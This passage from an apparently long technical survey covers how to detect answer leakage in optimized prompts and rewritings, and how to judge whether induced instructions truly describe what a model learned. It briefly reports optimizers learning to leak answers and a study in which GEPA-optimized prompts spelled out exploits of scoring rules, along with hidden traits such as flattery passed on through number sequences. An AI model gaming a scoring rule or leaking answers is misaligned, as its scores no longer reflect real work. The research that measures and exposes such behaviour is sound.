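These results include no writer trained without a safeguard, so they do not measure the value of preventing leaks. Batorski and Swoboda compared writers trained with and without safeguards on 2,000 new problems from DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. The leaks did more damage as the executor grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters, whereas larger executors did better with prompts from the safeguarded writers. This is probably because a large executor that repeats a small writer's answer also repeats its mistakes. Batorski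 and Swoboda concede that the safeguards make prompts less specific to their input.

A system with safeguards can still produce prompts that nearly answer the question. One GPS prompt for summarizing a chat practically gives the summary in its list of details to include: Mr Williams invites Ms Blair for coffee, she is enthusiastic, they discuss a café, and they agree on a time. The training included no summarization, and both safeguards stop when training ends.

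Judges can also inspect whole-task instructions, as in the AgentGrad audit by Chu and colleagues. A judge doing this needs the demonstrations as well as the instruction to distinguish copied examples from invented ones.

### Measuring how predictable the answer becomes

ReQueR, the system in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), uses neither string matching nor a judge's verdict. It trains a small model to rewrite individual questions more clearly before another model answers them. Like the GPS writer, the small model can learn to leak an answer it has worked out itself.

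ReQueR checks for this with a separate language model, which calculates how predictable the reference answer y is after the original question x and after the rewritten question x′. The measure is perplexity. For an answer of L tokens,

PPL(y | x) = P(y | x)^(−1/L)

If the answer is a single token, its perplexity is one divided by its probability. ReQueR deducts a point from the reward if

PPL(y | x) / PPL(y | x′) > 5

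apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In terms of description length, a ratio of 5 means that the rewriting has saved log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, per token of the answer.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the test with a problem about the number of real roots of an equation. The answer is 7, and its perplexity after the original question is 35.81. They tried three leaks:

| Leak in the rewritten question | Perplexity of the answer | Ratio |
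|---|---|---|
| The answer equals 2³ − 1 | 2.05 | 17.5 |
| The answer is seven | 1.10 | 32.6 |
| The roots add up to 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 | 1.83 | 19.6 |

A search for the character "7" would miss the first two, but all three ratios are far above the threshold.

Zhou and colleagues chose the threshold by running the test on a mix of legitimate rewritings of mathematics problems and versions with leaks they had inserted. Precision is the share of flagged rewritings that contain a leak, and recall is the share of leaks that the test flags. At a threshold of 1.5, precision was 0.828 and recall was 0.963. At 10, precision was 0.981 and recall was 0.502. They chose 5.0, which gave the best balance, with precision of about 0.97 and recall of 0.868. A model trained against the test may find leaks that are harder to detect than the inserted ones.

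Removing the penalty lowered the final system's accuracy by 0.6 to 2.2 points in tests with three executors on two sets of mathematics problems. Without the penalty, validation accuracy rose quickly during training and later declined. The exact threshold mattered little, as average accuracy varied by less than one point between thresholds of 2 and 7.

The test cannot detect a copied answer if the perplexity after the original question is already below the threshold, because perplexity cannot fall below one and the ratio therefore cannot exceed that original value. Zhou and colleagues point out that rewriting "What is 1+1?" as a request for the sum of 1 and 1 does not trigger a false alarm, since the perplexity only falls from 1.26 to 1.08. But adding "The answer is 2" would not trigger an alarm either. If a model considers the four options of a multiple-choice question equally likely, the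 perplexity is 4, so even a rewriting that names the right option stays below the threshold.

For whole-task instructions, the ratio has the opposite problem. If an executor without an instruction guesses among 26 letters, the perplexity of the right letter is 26. If the second-letter rule raises that letter's probability to 0.95, the perplexity falls to 1.05 and the ratio is about 25. The test would flag candidate A for making the right letter more likely, which is what an instruction should do. On the five known words, candidates B and C would have similar ratios, so the test would not distinguish copying from a rule.

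### Deleting or replacing the examples

Two other tests suit whole-task instructions. The deletion test scores the text again without its examples, as with the hyperbaton instruction. The substitution test replaces the examples with other valid ones from the same task, such as "planet → l" in place of "cat → a". If the original examples matter only as material for in-context learning, the replacements should work about as well.

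The following table gives the expected accuracy for the second-letter task, in per cent. The first number in each cell is for new words, which appear in neither set of examples, and the second is for the original five. The assumptions are that the executor always copies a listed answer correctly, and that it is right 95 per cent of the time with the rule, 80 per cent when it infers the rule from pairs, and 4 per cent when it guesses.

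| Instruction | Unchanged | Examples deleted | Examples replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the rule | 95 / 95 | Nothing to delete | Nothing to replace |
| A with "for example, cat → a" | 95 / 96 | 95 / 95 | 95 / 95 |
| B, copied demonstrations | 80 / 100 | 4 / 4 | 80 / 80 |
| C, read literally | 4 / 100 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 |

Deleting the pairs distinguishes candidate B from an illustrated rule, because B's accuracy on new words collapses without them. Replacing the pairs with new ones then distinguishes B from C. B's accuracy on the original words falls only to 80 per cent, because the executor can infer the rule from the new pairs, while C's falls to chance. If the executor infers the rule from C's entries, C behaves like B, and the test results correctly indicate that it succeeds through in-context learning.

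Wan and colleagues ran the deletion test on several optimized instructions besides the one for hyperbaton. Some instructions contained only examples, so deleting them left no text to score. An empty instruction can serve as the comparison in those cases.

Accuracy can fall after deletion even when the instruction contains a rule. *AlphaOPT* (2025) describes a system that collects written lessons on how to turn planning problems into mathematical programs, each with a principle and a worked example. Removing the examples but keeping the principles lowered accuracy by 4.1 points over all test problems and by 17.7 points on one difficult set. The examples apparently helped the executor apply the principles. Repeating the deletion test with a stronger executor, or giving the remaining text to a person, can show whether the stated rule is sufficient.

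Stable accuracy also does not prove that the remaining text states the rule. An executor may recognize a sentiment task from the labels "positive" and "negative" alone, or the tester may have missed some of the examples. Overlap counts can locate verbatim copies but not invented examples, which have no match in the data.

The result of the substitution test depends on the choice of replacements. A substitute set that also fits the first-vowel rule could lower the score. Since searched examples did better than random ones in the PaLM 2 experiments, a fall of a few points may mean only that the new examples are less helpful. Averaging over several random sets reduces this problem.

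### False alarms

Some text from the data belongs in a good instruction. A classification instruction has to name the labels, which are also the outputs in the demonstrations. An instruction that lists "positive" as a permitted label contains all three of the word's six-character sequences. If the original question doesn't mention the label, λ is 1 for every example with that label. Removing the label list from both texts before counting avoids this. Programming prompts also need the exact function name, because the tests call the function by it. This necessary overlap is one reason the AGOPS thresholds are above zero.

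Stock phrases also cause false alarms. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, the three prompts that overlapped with the data shared only a generic mathematical phrase or a standard pattern for true-or-false answers. A judge can similarly flag an illustration by mistake. One GPS prompt for sorting news contains a headline about LeBron James and the label "Sports", which answers a different question from the one the executor has to solve.

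A detail that is both a requirement and part of the answer, such as returning "None" for an empty string, is harder to classify. The detail comes from the reference program, but a user who wants that behaviour has to specify it. A similarity measure cannot be used to tell whether the detail belongs in the prompt, because the copied text is the same either way.

False alarms also become a larger share of all alarms when leaks are rare. The test's precision of 0.97 and recall of 0.868 imply that it flags about 2.7 per cent of legitimate rewritings, if the ReQueR benchmark contained equal numbers of leaking and legitimate ones. At that rate, about 37 per cent of alarms would be false if only 5 per cent of rewritings leaked. For a whole-task instruction, following an alarm with a deletion test is therefore better than rejecting the instruction automatically.

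## When the instruction is meant to explain what a model has learned

Researchers who want to know what a model has learned can collect its outputs and search for an instruction that makes an executor produce the same ones. If the search succeeds, it is tempting to read the instruction as a description of what the model learned. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. On the tested inputs, the executor's outputs match the model's. Execution accuracy measures this directly.
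2. The match extends to other inputs. It does not if the instruction is a lookup table or contains a patch that is wrong outside the sample.
3. The match comes from what the instruction states. Copied demonstrations state no rule. The executor may also know the answers already, or the wording may trigger the right behaviour by coincidence, as GPT-3's phrase about a friend did in the passive task.
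4. No different statement would match equally well. For words such as "cat" and "lemon", "Write the second letter" and "Write the first vowel" give the same answers.
5. The model itself follows the stated rule. If it had memorized the second letters of 10,000 common words, "Write the second letter" would predict its answers for all of them, but the model would have learned a table.

In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), Biddulph and Carroll applied GEPA to tasks with exploitable scoring rules and found that the resulting prompts described the exploits very clearly. They assume that an optimized prompt must state any strategy the optimizer has learned. GEPA changes only the prompt, so any change in the executor's behaviour must come from the prompt. But a prompt can cause a behaviour without stating it, for example through a few worked examples that the executor imitates.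 Prompts optimized for other tasks may therefore not describe the learned strategy.

### iPrompt

Singh, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining data patterns in natural language with language models*, judged whether an instruction was correct separately from how well it worked. Their method, iPrompt, searches for a readable text that explains a dataset:

1. Propose. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, reads examples from the data and writes several candidate instructions.
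2. Rank. GPT-J follows each candidate without seeing the examples. iPrompt keeps the candidates that give the right outputs the highest total log-probability.
3. Explore. iPrompt cuts each survivor off at a random point, GPT-J writes new endings, and the procedure returns to step 2.

Singh and colleagues tested iPrompt on 40 tasks with known rules. A program checked whether the top-ranked instruction contained a suitable keyword, and four doctoral students rated how interpretable and accurate it was. For comparison, AutoPrompt replaced one token at a time using the model's gradients, which indicate how a change in the text would affect the score. A third method sampled instructions without any search. The table gives the share of correct instructions by keyword and the human rating, both in per cent:

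| Tasks | iPrompt, correct | iPrompt, rating | AutoPrompt, correct | AutoPrompt, rating | No search, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in arithmetic | 60 | 60 | 13 | 25 | 3 |
| 10 with language, such as naming capitals | 37 | 56 | 7 | 21 | 1 |
| 20 from Instruction Induction | 28 | 42 | 8 | 21 | 1 |

The keyword check is crude. For addition, it accepts any instruction containing "add", "sum" or a plus sign, so it passes "Create a function named 'sum" and rejects "Combine the numbers". For the second-letter task, iPrompt's printed result begins "Who gave the answer" and does not describe the task.

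iPrompt's success in finding the right description depended on whether GPT-J could do the task when given the correct instruction. If it could not, that instruction had little advantage in the ranking. Singh and colleagues also tried adding examples to the executor's prompt during ranking. On arithmetic, this lowered the mean reciprocal rank (one divided by the rank of the first correct candidate, averaged over tasks) from 0.557 to 0.071. GPT-J could probably infer the task from the examples regardless of the instruction, so correct instructions no longer scored better. Copied demonstrations inside the candidates could have the same effect.

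An instruction could also work well without describing the task. On SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, the prompts iPrompt generated averaged 86.7 per cent accuracy with GPT-J, compared with 58.4 per cent for human-written prompts. iPrompt's best prompt was "It is clear from the sentence that all three actors have something". Singh and colleagues note that on such tasks iPrompt often recreated examples from the dataset.

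### A trait hidden in number sequences

Readers can often tell from the data whether an induced instruction is plausible, but not in subliminal learning, where a model trained on another model's outputs acquires a trait that nothing in those outputs visibly expresses. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) studied this case in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*.

Hu and colleagues gave a teacher model, Qwen2.5-7B, a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before a conversation) telling it to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and the researchers kept 10,000 correctly formatted responses for each animal. The task was to recover the teacher's instruction from the numbers.

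Each method searched for a prompt that made the same model likely to produce these responses. The score was the average negative log-likelihood on 500 held-out responses, where lower is better. This corresponds to the second part of a two-part code. For a prompt s and the teacher's prompt s*, the expected score is

constant + average over inputs x of KL(p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s))

The divergence is zero when the two prompts lead to the same output probabilities, so no prompt can have a better expected score than the teacher's own. Hu and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions on the model's weights, no other prompt can equal it. This rules out rival descriptions in theory, but in practice the data are finite, the teacher's sampling settings excluded some improbable tokens, and no search covers every prompt. The theorem also does not rank the prompts below the best one. A paraphrase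 of the teacher's prompt scores worse than the original and may not score better than gibberish.

The study compared three groups of methods:

- OPRO used GPT-5.4-mini to propose prompts and also showed it some of the data.
- GCG, AutoDAN, PGD and GBDA used gradients to choose tokens. AutoDAN and the versions of GCG and GBDA marked "fluent" also penalized improbable text.
- LARGO and SALVE, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced, trained a soft prompt and then asked the model to repeat its system prompt in words. LARGO used the answer to start another round of training. SALVE built the text sentence by sentence, sampling many continuations and keeping the four best-scoring versions.

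As a control, Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with an instruction that showed openly in the data, which was to use only numbers made of the digits 6 and 7. A program checked whether each recovered prompt mentioned the animal or the digits:

| Method | Score, animal data | Named the animal | Score, digit data | Named the digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's prompt | 0.410 | – | 0.138 | – |
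| Empty prompt | 0.523 | – | 1.252 | – |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 0.429 | 5 of 5 |
| GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 0.334 | 4 of 5 |
| GCG, fluent | 0.517 | 0 of 20 | 1.005 | 1 of 5 |
| AutoDAN | 0.511 | 0 of 20 | 1.183 | 0 of 5 |
| PGD | 0.461 | 0 of 20 | 0.742 | 2 of 5 |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 0.924 | 1 of 5 |
| GBDA, fluent | 0.558 | 0 of 20 | 1.178 | 0 of 5 |
| LARGO | 0.449 | 7 of 20 | 0.259 | 5 of 5 |
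| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 0.208 | 5 of 5 |

OPRO's success on the digit data shows that it could describe a pattern GPT-5.4-mini could detect in the examples. On the animal data, it returned generic prompts, such as one about following the user's instructions exactly, which scored worse than an empty prompt. The animal was detectable only through the probabilities Qwen2.5-7B assigned to the numbers.

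### Whether a better likelihood meant a truer description

On average, better scores went with naming the trait, since SALVE had the best score on both kinds of data and named the trait most often. But the score was an unreliable guide to individual descriptions. GBDA's prompts were gibberish and never named the animal, yet they achieved 63 per cent of the possible improvement over the empty prompt. On the eagle data, GBDA scored better than LARGO (0.457 against 0.462, where lower is better), although LARGO named the eagle in three of five runs. On the digit data, GCG's jumbled text scored better than OPRO's readable sentences.

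The clearest conflict came from teachers without a system prompt. Hu and colleagues gave these teachers an animal preference by adding a vector to their internal activations, then ran SALVE 108 times. In 22 runs, it returned a prompt naming the animal. In another 36, it considered such a prompt but chose one that scored better on the training examples. Hu and colleagues suggest that one prompt cannot express everything the vector changes, so a generic text may fit the numbers better. Naming the animal is also a low standard, since one prompt that passed for "dog" asks for a sentence containing the words dog, cat, owner, park and play.

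Questions about something other than numbers separated the methods better. When asked about its favourite animal, Qwen2.5-7B named the right one 88 per cent of the time with the prompts SALVE recovered, 38 per cent with LARGO's, 9 per cent with GBDA's and 4 per cent with an empty prompt. GBDA's prompts therefore made the numbers more likely but barely changed the preference. However, someone who did not already suspect a trait involving animals would not know to ask about them.

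A correct description of the data may not describe what a model learned from it. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3 models on numbers of this kind, and the models' stated preferences barely changed. Given the same data, SALVE still recovered prompts that named the animal. Those prompts described the teacher's instruction, which the trained models had not visibly adopted.

### Changing the executor

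Running an instruction on another executor takes little effort and can expose wording that suits only one model. Singh and colleagues tested this with instructions they had optimized for GPT-J. On arithmetic with GPT-J, iPrompt's readable instructions scored 51.5 per cent and AutoPrompt's token strings scored 41.6 per cent. With a model of 20 billion parameters, the scores were 54.4 and 23.2 per cent, so iPrompt's lead grew from about 10 points to 31.

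How well a prompt transfers to another model does not prove whether it describes the task correctly. With OPT 6.7B, a model of about GPT-J's size, the correct instructions scored 12.7 per cent and AutoPrompt's scored 18.9. Prompts can also transfer well without describing the task. On IMDB film reviews with GPT-3, iPrompt's prompts averaged 86.6 per cent and human-written ones 75.6, but iPrompt's best prompt was "This movie needs to be put up on my profile as my". Copied demonstrations should also transfer to any executor that learns well from examples.

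A weaker executor is useful if it can follow a rule but has trouble inferring one. InstructGPT was such an executor for the second-letter task, where it did far better with a stated rule than with five bare demonstrations. A stronger model might do well with both, so its scores would not distinguish the rule from the demonstrations. Researchers must therefore find a suitable executor and check it with a correct human-written instruction. In the arithmetic tests by Singh and colleagues, GPT-2 and a small version of GPT-Neo did not reliably follow even correct instructions, so their failures could not be used to judge a description.

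### Asking a reader to predict

If an instruction explains a model, a person who reads it should be able to predict the model's outputs on new inputs. Researchers call this simulatability. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a two-phase experiment that tests whether people predict a model better after seeing its explanations. The comparison matters because people may already predict the model well without the explanations. Gibberish that works on an executor should not help a person predict the model, but copied demonstrations might, so it makes sense to delete them before the test.

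Human studies are expensive, so many researchers use language models as stand-ins for people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defends this by citing a positive correlation between simulatability and human ratings of how useful an explanation is. But these models may bring the same background knowledge as an executor. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. They chose the test items so that each classifier was wrong on half of them, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50 per cent. With only the task description and the class names, the language models scored above 70 per cent on several datasets, evidently because they shared some of the classifiers' mistakes.

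Adding explanations had little effect on the predictions. In a task that involved telling dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, one explanation method associated dentists with teeth and dentistry, while another produced a concept about scholarship and professors. Both led to the same average score, 71.2 per cent.

Poché and colleagues also replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the language models would have to rely on the explanations. The best "explanation" then just revealed which class each label stood for. They recommend including this kind of leak as a baseline, testing on many of the classifier's errors, and choosing tasks that the predictor cannot easily solve without an explanation. They used predictors of at most 15 billion parameters without step-by-step reasoning, and larger ones might make better use of explanations.

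For an induced instruction, the most informative inputs are those on which the model doesn't give the obvious answer. If a sentiment classifier is right on 90 per cent of reviews, a reader who ignores the description and simply judges the reviews will predict 90 per cent of its outputs. To help with the rest, the description has to be informative as well as readable. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which used a language model as the predictor, found that the information in an explanation mattered more than its fluency.

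### Comparing with a known rule

The most direct test is to give a model a known rule and check whether the method recovers it, as in the animal experiments. Evaluators must then decide what counts as a match. A keyword check takes almost no effort but accepts a sentence that merely mentions a dog. Human raters are better at judging meaning, but they take time and can disagree.

In a further experiment on traits such as flattery, Hu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 read each recovered prompt and make five predictions about how training on the data would change a model. A second call to Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether any prediction matched the known trait. One recovered prompt included a promise to give only compliments, but also a warning about being very judgmental about carbs. It received full marks because one correct prediction out of five was enough. The test therefore measures whether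 a description contains the truth but does not penalize false additions. Someone who did not know the trait in advance could not tell from this prompt that the flattery was real and the remark about carbs was not.

Researchers can measure how often a method succeeds by testing it on rules they already know, but people most need descriptions of models whose rules they don't know. Singh and colleagues faced this problem when they applied iPrompt to brain scans of people listening to stories. For each small region of the brain, they used a predictive model to find the 15 words that excited it most, and GPT-J named a category for those words. Frequent answers included "material" and "color". They had no correct answers to compare these with, so they mapped how well each category suited 10,000 regions. Neighbouring regions had similar values, even though GPT-J had assessed every region separately.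 They take this as a sign that the categories reflect something real in the brain. But if neighbouring regions respond to similar words, many other category names would produce an equally smooth map.
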